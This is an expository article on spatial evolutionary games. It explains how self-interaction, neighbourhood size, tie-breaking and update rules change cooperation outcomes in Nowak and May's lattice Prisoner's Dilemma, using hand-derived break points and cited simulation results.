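# How neighbourhood size, self-interaction and noise change the results of spatial evolutionary games

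## Spatial games and the choices a modeller must make

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the payoff from each behaviour depends on what others do. Players need not reason; each has a strategy and earns payoffs by playing against others. Strategies that earn more become more common, either because successful animals leave more offspring or because people copy those who do well. In the earliest models everyone could meet everyone, but in spatial evolutionary games each player has a fixed place on a grid or network and plays with and copies only those nearby.

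In 1992 the theoretical biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May put players on a square grid, some of whom always cooperated while the rest always defected. Cooperators survived indefinitely in a game in which they would have died out if the players had mixed freely. Many studies followed, with other games, grids and rules of copying, and for a time most researchers believed that spatial structure generally helps cooperation. But *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009) points out that the results never fully agreed. To understand why, we need to know what goes into such a model.

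### The game

Nowak and May used the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a story in which a prosecutor separates two robbers and offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. They get early parole if both confess and token sentences if both stay silent. Staying silent is cooperation, since it helps the partner, and confessing is defection.

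Game theorists write the four payoffs as T (the temptation to defect against a cooperator), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector). A Prisoner's Dilemma is any game in which T > R > P > S. A player then earns more by defecting, whether the opponent cooperates (T > R) or defects (P > S). Yet two defectors earn P each, which is less than the R each would earn if both cooperated.

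Four payoffs are awkward to explore by simulation, so Nowak and May fixed three of them. Mutual cooperation pays 1, a defector earns b from a cooperator, with b greater than 1, and everything else pays 0:

| A player who... | meets a cooperator | meets a defector |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 1 | 0 |
| defects | b | 0 |

The single number b, the temptation, now measures how hard the dilemma is. But the simplification also makes P and S equal, so a player facing a defector earns nothing whichever move it makes, and defection is no longer strictly better in every case. Game theorists call this a "weak" Prisoner's Dilemma. In the ordinary game, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Szabó and Fáth (2007) note in their review, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, that in the weak game one player defecting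 while the other cooperates is also an equilibrium, because the cooperator would gain nothing by defecting.

The weak game also borders on the Snowdrift game, which biologists call Hawk–Dove and others call Chicken. If S rises even slightly above P, cooperating becomes the better reply to a defector, and cooperators survive without any help from spatial structure. Nowak and May's choice of the weak game may therefore have made cooperation easier. They checked, and Szabó and Fáth report that the spatial game behaved in qualitatively the same way when S was slightly below P, though this does not settle the matter for larger penalties.

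### What happens without space

The benchmark for any spatial result is the well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone. Suppose that a share x of a large population cooperates and that every player plays z games with random partners. A cooperator meets zx other cooperators on average and earns 1 from each. A defector meets just as many and earns b from each. Their average payoffs are

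U(C) = zx and U(D) = bzx,

so defectors earn b times as much as cooperators for as long as there is anyone to exploit.

The usual way to turn payoffs into change over time is the replicator equation, under which a strategy's share grows in proportion to the gap between its own payoff and the population's average. With two strategies it reads

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[U(C) − U(D)] = −(b − 1)zx²(1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative whenever x lies between 0 and 1. Cooperators decline from any mixed starting point and never recover.

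One could object that the replicator equation leaves no room for error. Under a rule called pairwise imitation, players compare themselves with one random other player and sometimes copy someone who is doing worse; a parameter K, the noise, sets how often. Szabó and Fáth derive the corresponding equation:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh([U(C) − U(D)]/2K).

Tanh ranges from −1 to 1 and has the same sign as its argument. Since U(D) exceeds U(C), the share of cooperators again falls to zero, and z and K affect only how fast. With b = 1.85, z = 8 and half the population cooperating, cooperators earn 4 and defectors 7.4. The cooperators' share then falls at a rate of 0.23 per unit of time at K = 1 and 0.04 at K = 10. The decline slows but does not stop as cooperators become rare, because defectors find fewer of them to exploit.

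The argument depends on imitation. Szabó and Fáth contrast it with a noisy "best response" rule, under which players work out which move would give a higher payoff against their current partners and occasionally get it wrong. Some cooperators then remain at any noise level above zero, because players keep choosing cooperation by mistake even if nobody around them cooperates. The share of cooperators climbs towards one half as K grows without limit. Imitators cannot reintroduce cooperation in this way because they can only copy a strategy that somebody already plays.

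So if a modeller assumes a well-mixed population of imitators, the other modelling choices matter fairly little. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), who compare many such models in their review *Evolutionary game theory*, conclude more generally that the choice of update rule usually doesn't change the outcome in an unstructured population but is crucial in a structured one.

### Neighbours

The most common structure is a square lattice, a grid with one player on every site. Most studies use one of two neighbourhoods. The von Neumann neighbourhood consists of the four nearest sites, to the north, south, east and west, so z = 4. The Moore neighbourhood adds the four diagonal sites, so z = 8. Most modellers join opposite edges of the grid so that every player has the same number of neighbours. Otherwise, with a Moore neighbourhood, a player on the border would have five neighbours and a player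 in a corner would have three.

In the textbook chapter *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm distinguish between the neighbours a player plays with and the neighbours that player can observe when revising a strategy. Most models use the same set for both, but the two sets can differ. A plant, for example, might compete with the plants next to it but scatter its seed much further.

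The distinction between the neighbours a player plays with and those it copies can change results. Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, describe a model by Eshel, Sansone and Shaked in which players on a line play with a fixed number of neighbours on each side and copy from a possibly different number. When both numbers are large, which strategies are stable depends only on the ratio between them, and cooperation wins if each player observes many others before imitating one. Hoffman and Waring simulated repeated games on a circle and found that local learning always fostered cooperation. The effect of local play was less clear and depended on how the competing strategies happened to cluster.

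### Two rules for copying

After the games, each player's score is normally the sum of its payoffs. An update rule then uses the scores to determine the players' new strategies. Most results on spatial games were obtained with one of two such rules.

Under imitate-the-best, a player adopts the strategy of whoever scored highest among itself and its neighbours, so it keeps its own strategy if it scored highest. The rule is deterministic apart from ties, which different versions handle slightly differently. In the textbook chapter, the player chooses at random among the top scorers. Roca and colleagues, who call the rule unconditional imitation, let a player switch only if a neighbour has scored strictly higher.

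Pairwise imitation asks less of the player. It picks one neighbour at random, compares the two scores and copies that neighbour's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K]).

If the scores are equal, the probability of copying is one half. It rises towards 1 if the neighbour has done better and falls towards 0 if the neighbour has done worse, and K determines how sharply. A player copies a neighbour whose score is lower by 1 about once in 22,000 comparisons at K = 0.1, about once in eight at K = 0.5, and nearly half the time at K = 10, where scores hardly matter. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, used this rule to study the effect of noise on Nowak and May's game. Other authors call it the Fermi rule, after a formula of the same shape in physics, and write β for 1/K.

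A value of K means little without the payoffs, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving K. Imitate-the-best doesn't depend on the scale of the payoffs, because multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

As the noise K approaches 0, pairwise imitation does not turn into imitate-the-best. A player still consults only one randomly chosen neighbour, and copies any neighbour that is doing better than itself, even if another is doing better still. Suppose a defector has one very successful cooperating neighbour and seven defecting neighbours who are each doing slightly better than it is. It is certain to become a cooperator under imitate-the-best, but has only a one-in-eight chance of doing so under pairwise imitation with almost no noise. Szabó and Tőke point out that randomness remains in their model even at K = 0, in the choice of who revises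 and whom they look at.

### The Nowak and May model

The idea of playing on a grid was not new in 1992. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had already placed players on one in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), with four neighbours each and a rule of copying the most successful. His players met repeatedly, though, and could punish a defector in later rounds. Nowak and May took away memory and retaliation. In the version of their model that became standard, every site starts as a cooperator or a defector at random, and then the following cycle repeats:

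1. Each player plays one game with each of its eight Moore neighbours and one game against its own strategy.
2. Each player adds up the payoffs from these nine games.
3. Each player finds the highest score among itself and its eight neighbours and notes the strategy that earned it.
4. All players switch to the strategy they have noted at the same moment.

In the first step, each player also plays against itself, which is a peculiarity of this model. *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) therefore calls the neighbourhood "8+1". The game against oneself gives every cooperator one extra point and every defector nothing. In the fourth step, updating is synchronous, so all players revise their strategies at the same time; under asynchronous updating they revise one after another.

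When the temptation to defect, b, is 1.85 and 90 per cent of the players start as cooperators, both strategies persist. Clusters of cooperators keep growing, colliding and breaking up, while the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318. Most starting states lead to the same share. Nowak and Sigmund give it as 0.3178 for any b between 1.8 and 2, and show runs that reach it from a random mixture and from a single defector among cooperators. In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, the share would be zero.

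Cooperators survive by forming clusters. When b = 1.85, a lone cooperator among defectors earns 1, from the game against itself, while each of its neighbours earns 1.85 from it, so it vanishes at the next update. In a two-by-two block, each cooperator earns 4, three from the other cooperators and one from itself. No defector outside touches more than two of them, so none earns more than 3.7. Every defector next to the block therefore copies a higher-scoring cooperator, and the block grows to four by four. Along the straight side of a larger block, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and earns 6. The defector opposite touches three cooperators and earns 5.55, so the block expands again.

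Cooperators do not take over because a cooperator can never earn more than 9, while a defector who touches five cooperators earns 9.25. A single defector in a field of cooperators earns 14.8, and all eight of its neighbours copy it. Each corner of the resulting three-by-three block touches five cooperators, so the block grows again, to five by five. The middle of each side is now out of the corners' reach, so cooperators regain ground there while the corners continue to advance. Repetition of this process produces the model's famous symmetrical, carpet-like patterns. Defectors also hold back clusters of cooperators that grow towards each other, because a defector in the gap can exploit both clusters at once.

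Cooperators thus gain along straight fronts, defectors gain at corners and in gaps, and the two processes balance at a cooperator share of 0.318, a figure that comes from simulation. In 1999, Nowak and Sigmund saw little hope of fully understanding such models mathematically. In this range of b, the final share does not depend on the starting state. Over most other values, according to Szabó and Fáth, the pattern freezes or alternates between a few fixed states, and the final share of cooperators depends on how many there were at the start.

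### What could have been otherwise

Opinions differ on how much of this a modeller could change without losing the result. Nowak and Sigmund write that the main results do not depend on whether players have four neighbours or eight, or on whether they play against themselves. Roca and colleagues conclude from their own simulations that spatial structure has no general effect on cooperation at all, and that its influence depends on the game and above all on the update rule. Both claims can be tested, since each feature of the 1992 model has an obvious alternative:

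| Feature | Nowak and May's choice | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with a defector | pays the same as mutual defection | pays less than mutual defection |
| Number of neighbours z | eight | four, or another lattice or network |
| Self-interaction | included | left out |
| Players one may copy | the same neighbours one plays with | a wider or narrower circle |
| Update rule | imitate-the-best | pairwise imitation |
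| Errors in copying | none | more or fewer, depending on K |
| Timing | synchronous | asynchronous |

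## Playing against oneself

In Nowak and May's model, each player also plays against its own strategy, and this self-interaction gives cooperators one extra point. If n of a player's neighbours cooperate, a cooperator scores n + 1 instead of n, and a defector scores bn with or without self-interaction.

The bonus would help cooperators even without any spatial structure. Suppose that a share x of a well-mixed population cooperates and that everyone plays z random partners and also themselves. Average payoffs are then

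U(C) = zx + 1 and U(D) = bzx.

When players also play against themselves, cooperators do better than defectors while they are rare, and the two payoffs are equal when the fraction of cooperators is x = 1/[z(b − 1)]. With z = 8 and b = 1.85, the population settles at about 15 per cent cooperators. The benchmark of zero in the previous section holds only without self-interaction.

If the bonus a cooperator gets from playing itself is spread over its eight games with neighbours, the scores are the same as in a game where a cooperator scores 1.125 against another cooperator and 0.125 against a defector. For b above 1.125, that is a Snowdrift game, so Nowak and May's players face a milder dilemma than the one in the payoff table.

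### What self-interaction is not

Self-interaction affects a player's payoff, and is easy to confuse with a feature of the copying rule, that players count themselves among those they may copy. Under imitate-the-best, a player keeps its strategy if it scored highest, whether or not its score included a game against itself. In *Robustness and fragility*, another chapter of their textbook, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) give each player one list of the players it plays with and another of those it may copy. Switching off self-interaction removes the player from its own first list only. If the player were missing from the second list too, a lone defector among cooperators would always turn into a cooperator, however much it earned, because it would have only cooperators to copy.

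Some papers also use "self-interaction" to mean a reluctance to change strategy. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki, 2025) links each player to itself, which adds a game against the player's own strategy and also makes the player more likely to keep that strategy. *The conflict between self-interaction and updating passivity in the evolution of cooperation* (Wang, Zhu and Szolnoki, 2023) gives each effect its own weight and finds that, under weak selection, playing against oneself makes cooperation easier to sustain, while reluctance to change makes it harder. A result about "self-interaction" can therefore be hard to interpret without knowing which of these effects the model includes.

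### Why outcomes change in jumps

Under imitate-the-best, only the order of the scores matters. Changing b can alter that order only between a cooperator and a defector. A cooperator's score is a whole number n and a defector's is mb, where m is also a whole number, so their order can change only at b = n/m.

These ratios are called break points. With eight neighbours and no self-interaction, ten lie between 1 and 2: 8/7, 7/6, 6/5, 5/4, 4/3, 7/5, 3/2, 8/5, 5/3 and 7/4. Self-interaction lets a cooperator score 9, which adds 9/8, 9/7 and 9/5. *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* (Wu, Fu and Wang, 2022) lists all thirteen.

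Changing b between two neighbouring break points has no effect. With self-interaction there is no break point between 9/5 and 2, so runs at b = 1.81 and b = 1.99 that begin from the same arrangement stay identical at every site. Many break points also make little difference in practice, because the configurations in which they matter seldom arise.

### Fronts and corners

A hand calculation gives the most important break points. On a long straight boundary between cooperators and defectors, each boundary cooperator has five cooperating neighbours, two beside it and three behind, and so earns 5. The defector opposite touches three cooperators and earns 3b. That defector becomes a cooperator if 5 is greater than 3b, so cooperators advance when b is below 5/3. With self-interaction, the boundary cooperator earns 6, and cooperators advance when b is below 2.

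Above that value the front stops, but it retreats only at a higher b. A cooperator on the boundary also has neighbours behind it that are surrounded by eight cooperators and earn 8. Defectors push the front back only if their payoff, 3b, exceeds 8, which requires b above 8/3, or above 3 with self-interaction.

In a square block of defectors, those at the corners earn the most, 5b each, because they touch five cooperators. A cooperator next to a corner also has cooperating neighbours that touch no defectors and earn 8, so it switches to defection only if 5b exceeds 8.

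| | Without self-interaction | With self-interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators advance along straight fronts | b below 5/3 | b below 2 |
| Defectors advance from corners | b above 8/5 | b above 9/5 |
| Both happen | 8/5 to 5/3 | 9/5 to 2 |

The model became famous for a range of temptations in which cooperators and defectors continually invade each other. Leaving out self-interaction moves this range to lower temptations and narrows it from 1/5 to 1/15. The extra point a cooperator gets from playing itself raises the upper limit by 1/3, because the competing defector there exploits three cooperators, but raises the lower limit by only 1/5, because the defector there exploits five.

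*Robustness and fragility* reports that cooperation could not spread without self-interaction at b = 1.85, Nowak and May's usual example. This is expected, since 1.85 is well above 5/3.

Within their respective ranges, the two versions give more similar results. Soares and Martinez, in *The geometrical pattern of the evolution of cooperation*, ran 1,000 simulations of each version on a grid of 200 by 200 players, starting with 60 per cent cooperators. The share of cooperators settled at 0.318 with self-interaction and b = 1.95, and at 0.299 without it and b = 1.65. Without self-interaction, cooperators got no bonus from playing themselves, so their survival was due to spatial structure alone. Nowak and Sigmund's remark that the main results do not depend on self-interaction is true only of the kinds of behaviour that occur, because they occur at different temptations in the two versions.

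Soares and Martinez did find that the clusters grew roughly square with self-interaction, whereas without it they were round and broke up more easily. Without self-interaction, the share of cooperators also oscillated on its way to the final value, although it then fluctuated much less from run to run.

The payoffs at a cluster's corners explain the shapes. A cooperator at the corner of a square cluster has three cooperating neighbours, so it earns 3, or 4 with self-interaction. The defector diagonally outside that corner touches only one cooperator, but two of its defecting neighbours each touch two cooperators and earn 2b. With self-interaction, 4 is greater than 2b whenever b is below 2, so the defector at the corner becomes a cooperator and the cluster stays square as it grows. Without self-interaction, 3 is greater than 2b only when b is below 3/2, so for b between 8/5 and 5/3 the sides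 of a cluster advance while its corners stay behind.

The same two comparisons determine whether a block of four cooperators can grow. With self-interaction, it grows for any b below 2. Without self-interaction, it disappears if b is above 3/2, and cooperators need at least a two-by-three block, whose middle players earn 5, to expand at b = 1.65. If a random 10 per cent of players cooperate at the start, a given two-by-two square consists entirely of cooperators one time in 10,000, and a given two-by-three rectangle one time in a million.

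### How long the balance lasts

On a finite grid, the interaction between fronts and corners must eventually settle into a repeating pattern. Each site has two possible states, so the number of arrangements is finite, and the deterministic rule gives each arrangement exactly one successor. Some arrangement must therefore recur, and the run repeats from then on. Wu and colleagues prove this for any network and a large class of games, except at break points, where ties can occur. On a four-by-four grid, they sorted all 65,536 arrangements by where they led and found only six possible endings: full cooperation, full defection and four cycles.

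The time a grid takes to enter a cycle depends greatly on b. With self-interaction and b = 1.751, just below the range of mutual invasion, even grids of 400 by 400 entered a cycle within tens to thousands of generations. At b = 1.951, grids of 30 by 30 generally took millions or tens of millions. Wu and colleagues also ran Nowak and May's carpet-like pattern, which grows from one defector at the centre of a 99-by-99 grid, until it entered a cycle of four steps after 1,016,833,950 generations. By then only about 1 per cent of the players cooperated (96 of 9,801, in sixteen rotating clusters of six), instead of the familiar 32 per cent.

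Without self-interaction, cooperation can disappear from small grids. In *Global Patterns from Local Interactions*, Wiederien and Udwadia placed one defector among cooperators on grids with joined edges, with b between 8/5 and 5/3. Defection spread to every player after 24 rounds on a 19 by 19 grid, 111 rounds on a 29 by 29 grid and 2,437 rounds on a 59 by 59 grid.

The steep rise in these times suggests that the balance can outlast any practical simulation on a large grid. Shares such as 0.318 and 0.299 still usefully describe what one would see there, but they describe a very long transitional phase. In a small population, the final state can be quite different.

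### One defector among cooperators

When the temptation b is lower, defectors can't spread far. If players do not play against themselves and b is slightly above 1, a lone defector exploits eight cooperators and earns 8b. No cooperator earns more than 8, so all eight neighbours copy the defector, forming a three-by-three block of defectors.

The new defectors have spoiled each other's earnings. Those at the corners of the block touch five cooperators and earn 5b, those in the middle of each side touch three and earn 3b, and the one at the centre earns nothing. The cooperators around the block earn between 5 and 7. Each defector now looks for the highest score it can see:

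- A corner defector sees a cooperator who earns 7, diagonally outside the block. It switches back if 5b is less than 7, so if b is below 7/5.
- A defector in the middle of a side sees cooperators who earn at most 6, and two corner defectors who earn 5b. It switches back if b is below 6/5.
- The defector at the centre sees only defectors and does not change.

When b is below 6/5, all eight new defectors return to cooperation, leaving only the original one, and the number of defectors alternates between 1 and 9. When b is between 6/5 and 7/5, only the corners return to cooperation, leaving a plus-shaped group of five defectors. Each arm of the plus earns 5b from its five cooperating neighbours, but some of those neighbours now earn 7, so all four arms switch back at the next step, and the number of defectors runs 1, 9, 5, 1. When b is between 7/5 and 8/5, no defector has reason to switch, so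 all nine remain.

Szabó and Fáth say that the pattern alternates between one defector and a three-by-three block over the whole range from 1 to 7/5, which leaves out the plus-shaped stage. The simulations of Wiederien and Udwadia agree with the hand calculation. They produced a two-step cycle up to 6/5, a three-step cycle from there to 7/5, and a fixed pattern from there to 8/5.

Adding one point to every cooperator's score gives the corresponding ranges with self-interaction:

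| Number of defectors, starting from one | Without self-interaction | With self-interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 7/8 to 1 | 1 to 9/8 |
| 1, 9, 1 | 1 to 6/5 | 9/8 to 7/5 |
| 1, 9, 5, 1 | 6/5 to 7/5 | 7/5 to 8/5 |
| 1, 9, then no change | 7/5 to 8/5 | 8/5 to 9/5 |
| Spreads beyond the first nine | above 8/5 | above 9/5 |

Above these ranges, a greater temptation can lead to fewer defectors. On their 59-by-59 grid without self-interaction, Wiederien and Udwadia found that one initial defector led to 89 per cent defectors for b between 5/3 and 7/4, but only 15 per cent, in an X shape, for b between 7/4 and 2. Only one payoff comparison changes at 7/4, above which a defector with four cooperating neighbours scores more than a cooperator with seven.

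### The odd result at b = 1.4

The lone defector also helps to explain an odd result. Roca and colleagues simulated the game without self-interaction on a grid where each player has eight neighbours, starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. When they plotted the final share of cooperators against the temptation, b, a single point at b = 1.4 was out of line with the points on either side, at 1.3999 and 1.4001.

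At b = 1.4, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 7, the same as a cooperator with seven, so the outcome depends on the rule for ties. Roca and colleagues' players switch only for a strictly higher score. A defector who earns 5b therefore keeps defecting next to a cooperator who earns 7, as it would if b were slightly higher, while a cooperator who earns 7 may keep cooperating next to a defector who earns 5b, as it would if b were slightly lower. Because the model follows different rules at exactly 1.4 than at values just above or below it, there is no reason to expect its result at 1.4 to lie between the results at those values.

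The textbook sets the same case as an exercise, but its program breaks ties at random, which has a larger effect. Each corner of the three-by-three block has an even chance of switching back to cooperation. If all four do, the remaining defectors form a plus, and each of its arms also faces a tie and an even chance of switching. If exactly one arm stays, two defectors are left side by side. Each touches seven cooperators and earns 9.8, so all the cooperators around them defect, which makes a block of twelve in total. The group can keep growing by repeating such steps, whereas at 1.3999 or 1.4001 a lone defector's group never exceeds nine.

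The singularity is a real property of the model, not a rounding error. Computers store 1.4 inexactly, so adding it up five times does not give exactly 7, but *Robustness and fragility* rules out rounding as the cause by pointing to equivalent whole-number payoffs. For example, multiplying every payoff by five raises the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 and the temptation to 7, and the tie becomes 35 against 35. The singularity would vanish, however, if payoffs varied even slightly from player to player.

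### Random starting states

Szabó and Fáth compared the two versions over a range of values of the temptation b, on a grid of a million sites with eight neighbours each. Every run began with a random half of the players cooperating. With self-interaction, cooperators and defectors coexisted up to larger values of b, and the share of cooperators changed abruptly at break points, as expected from the calculations above.

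Their results for different values of b are not equally robust, however, because outside the ranges of mutual invasion the final share of cooperators depends on the starting state. In a separate test without self-interaction, Szabó and Fáth varied the initial share and repeated each run ten times. The results varied much more when few players cooperated at the start, because compact clusters then rarely form by chance.

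Cooperators can survive even at values of b where their straight fronts no longer advance. A rectangular block of cooperators at least three sites on each side can survive for b between 5/3 and 8/3, or between 2 and 3 with self-interaction, because its inner members earn enough to keep the outer ones from switching. The block can't grow, so the number of cooperators that remain depends on how many such blocks the starting state produced.

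Pereira, Martinez and Espíndola (2007), in *Exhaustive exploration of Prisoner's Dilemma parameter space in one-dimensional cellular automata*, varied both the temptation and the initial share. They put 1,000 players on a line, each with four neighbours on either side, and averaged over 1,000 random starting arrangements. The table gives the lowest initial share of cooperators, in steps of ten percentage points, from which cooperators ended up in the majority:

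| Temptation b | Without self-interaction | With self-interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 50% | 20% |
| 1.4 | 60% | 50% |
| 1.6 | 70% | 60% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 70% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% |

A value of 100 per cent means that cooperators were in the majority only if there were no defectors at the start. Self-interaction makes the most difference at b = 1.2 and b = 1.8. Pereira and colleagues also found that the results with and without self-interaction became more alike as the number of neighbours grew, which makes sense because one extra point counts for less in a larger total. With about twenty neighbours, the main remaining difference was at temptations below 1.1, where self-interaction still let cooperators succeed from a small initial share. The percentages do not carry over to Nowak and May's model, because they come from players on a line rather than a square grid.

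### Does self-interaction belong in the model?

Killingback and Doebeli argued in 1996 that whether to include self-interaction depends on what a site represents. Leaving it out is natural if a site holds one individual, but including it may be more natural if the site holds a population whose members all use the same strategy, because those members also interact with each other.

Soares and Martinez make the same distinction. They accept self-interaction for sites that represent groups, but find it hard to justify as social or biological behaviour when each site is an individual. Wiederien and Udwadia, who had crime and other social behaviour in mind, mostly leave it out. Wang and colleagues support including it because some organisms' offspring stay close to the parent, so these organisms often meet copies of their own strategy.

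The argument from groups is reasonable, but it supports a more general rule than Nowak and May's. Their model gives the game within a site the same weight as a game with any one neighbour, so games within sites make up one ninth of the total. Members of a real group might deal with each other far more often than with outsiders, or hardly at all. Wang and colleagues allow for this by letting the weight take any value between 0 and 1. The group interpretation also requires every member of a group to change strategy at once when a neighbouring group does better, which might suit a colony that is wiped out and replaced by another better than it suits a village.

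When each player is an individual, the version without self-interaction is the better default. Cooperation can still survive in it, but cooperators and defectors continually invade each other over a range of parameter values only a third as wide as with self-interaction.

### Other dilemmas

Self-interaction favours cooperators in other dilemmas too, because two cooperators earn more from each other than two defectors do. Wang and colleagues tested this by simulating the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt on a square lattice where payoffs had only a small effect on copying. In the Stag Hunt, it is best to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector. In all three games, stronger self-interaction helped cooperation and outweighed an equally strong reluctance to change strategy.

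Other researchers have made the bonus adjustable. In *Impact of self interaction on the evolution of cooperation*, Ding, Wang and Zhang (2016) gave cooperators an additional payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they tried a fixed amount, a random positive amount and a random amount that could be positive or negative, and their simulations showed that such payoffs can promote cooperation. In *Impact of self-interaction on evolution of cooperation in voluntary prisoner's dilemma game*, Niu, Mao and Zhao (2018) added a third type of player, the loner, who stays out of the game. Only cooperators received a reward for playing against themselves. As the reward increased, cooperation became much more common and cooperators formed very large clusters.

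Cooperation unsurprisingly spreads when cooperators receive a bonus, and adding a bonus of any chosen size is different from adding one more game under the same payoffs. These two studies are better read as evidence about subsidies for cooperation than as support for Nowak and May's original choice to include self-interaction.

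## The number of partners

Nowak and May gave each player eight partners. With more partners, a cluster protects cooperators less, because its members play more of their games with outsiders. With very few partners, cooperators cannot earn enough from each other to compete with defectors.

A short calculation shows how protection weakens. Suppose that each player on a square lattice plays with everyone in a square that reaches r sites in every direction. The number of neighbours is then z = 4r(r + 1), which is 8 for r = 1, 24 for r = 2 and 120 for r = 5. On a straight front, without self-interaction, a boundary cooperator has (r + 1)(2r + 1) − 1 cooperating neighbours and the defector opposite has r(2r + 1). The cooperator earns more than that defector only if

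b < 1 + 2/(2r + 1).

This limit is 5/3 for r = 1, 7/5 for r = 2 and 13/11 for r = 5, and it approaches 1 as r grows. In a wide neighbourhood, adjacent players have nearly the same neighbours, so a defector earns nearly b times as much as the cooperator next to it, as it would in a well-mixed population.

The disadvantage of few partners for cooperators is clearest on a line where each player has one neighbour on either side. As Szabó and Fáth point out, a cooperator next to a defector earns at most 1 there, while the defector earns at least b. Cooperators therefore always earn less than the defectors next to them, and eventually die out under pairwise imitation. Under imitate-the-best they can survive, because a cooperator at the end of a row can copy the one behind it, which earns 2, but they cannot spread. With two neighbours on either side, some cooperators can earn more than a neighbouring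 defector. For example, a cooperator one place behind the front earns 3 and the neighbouring defector at the front earns 2b, so the cooperator does better if b is below 3/2.

### Straight fronts

Under imitate-the-best, a defector can look past the cooperator opposite. It copies the highest score within r sites, and the best-placed cooperator in view stands r rows away. That cooperator's square contains 2r rows of cooperators and one row of defectors, so it earns 2r(2r + 1) − 1, where the 1 stands for the cooperator itself. No defector earns more than those in the front row, who get br(2r + 1) each. Cooperators therefore advance if

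b < 2 − 1/[r(2r + 1)].

The limit on b is 5/3 for r = 1 and 1.9 for r = 2. With self-interaction, the cooperator earns one more point, which raises the limit to exactly 2 for every r. Straight fronts also do not retreat when b is below 2. Without self-interaction, defectors can push them back only if b exceeds 4(r + 1)/(2r + 1), which is always greater than 2.

At corners, wider neighbourhoods help defectors instead. A defector at the corner of a large square block touches r(3r + 2) cooperators. The cooperators next to it switch if it earns more than z, the score of a cooperator with no defecting neighbours, which happens when b exceeds 4(r + 1)/(3r + 2). Without self-interaction, the two limits are:

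| Radius r | Neighbours z | Cooperators advance along straight fronts | Defectors advance from corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | b below 1.667 | b above 1.600 |
| 2 | 24 | b below 1.900 | b above 1.500 |
| 3 | 48 | b below 1.952 | b above 1.455 |
| 5 | 120 | b below 1.982 | b above 1.412 |

The range in which both happen thus grows from 1/15 at r = 1 to more than 1/2 at r = 5.

Fronts behave similarly in the donation game, a stricter dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit B, so cooperating with a defector is worse than defecting. The same comparison of scores shows that straight fronts advance if B/c exceeds 4r/(2r − 1), which is 4 for r = 1, 8/3 for r = 2 and close to 2 when r is large. More neighbours make this condition easier to meet, but under weak selection they make cooperation harder, since the condition that Zeng and colleagues use requires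 B/c to exceed roughly z in a large population.

### Starting a cluster

When neighbourhoods are wide, cooperation fails mainly because a cluster of cooperators has to be much larger before it can grow. Losses along straight fronts don't explain the failure, since those fronts hold up well.

A square block of cooperators with at most r sites on each side always disappears when defectors surround it. A defector beside the block interacts with all its members and earns b from each, while a member earns at most 1 from each. In a larger block with m sites on each side, where m is at most 2r, the best-placed cooperators still interact with the whole block and earn m² if self-interaction is included. The best-placed defector interacts with only r of the block's m rows and earns brm. The block therefore grows only if m is greater than br.

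When b = 1.85, the smallest block of cooperators that can grow is two by two for r = 1, four by four for r = 2 and six by six for r = 3. If a random half of the players cooperate at the start, a given two-by-two square has a one in 16 chance of consisting entirely of cooperators. The chance is one in 65,536 for a four-by-four square and one in 69 billion for a six-by-six square. A grid of a million sites would start with about fifteen of the four-by-four blocks and almost certainly no six-by-six blocks. Even a complete block may fail to grow if stray cooperators nearby raise the scores of the defectors around it.

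Clusters can also form during the first few updates, but this too becomes less likely as z increases. In a random half-and-half mixture, a typical cooperator has z/2 cooperating neighbours, give or take about (√z)/2, and the average defector scores (b − 1)z/2 more than it does. With b = 1.5 and z = 8, the defector's lead is 2 and the typical variation is 1.4, so some cooperators outscore the defectors around them by chance. With z = 120, the lead is 30 and the variation is only 5.5, so hardly any do.

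Starting clusters matter even with eight neighbours. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, simulated imitate-the-best without self-interaction on a 100-by-100 grid, with 1,000 runs at each value of b and a random half of the players cooperating at the start. After about 100 steps, the average share of cooperators was 0.43 at b = 1.60, 0.21 at b = 1.65 and 0.0002 at b = 1.67, just above the limit of 5/3 for straight fronts. At b = 1.65, three-by-three blocks could still grow, but the irregular clusters that had started most of the growth at lower b stalled or broke up. Segovia-Martin attributes the fall in cooperation before b reaches 5/3 to a shortage of viable starting clusters.

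This explanation is probably incomplete, because the steep fall begins near 8/5, where defectors start to advance from corners. The evidence is clearer above 5/3, where no front advances, because the only clusters that lasted were the rectangular blocks described in the previous section. The number of partners does not determine the outcome on its own. When Segovia-Martin ran the model on a random network in which everyone had eight neighbours, the share had already fallen to 0.19 at b = 1.45.

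### More neighbours under pairwise copying

When players compare themselves with one neighbour at a time, the results depend more directly on z. Szabó and Fáth describe simulations by Santos and Pacheco on a ring, with z/2 neighbours on either side of each player. A player picked a random neighbour and, if that neighbour had earned more, copied it with a probability proportional to the difference. Cooperators could survive when z was between 4 and about 64, and the range of temptations at which both strategies coexisted narrowed as z increased. Tang and colleagues obtained similar results with a different rule.

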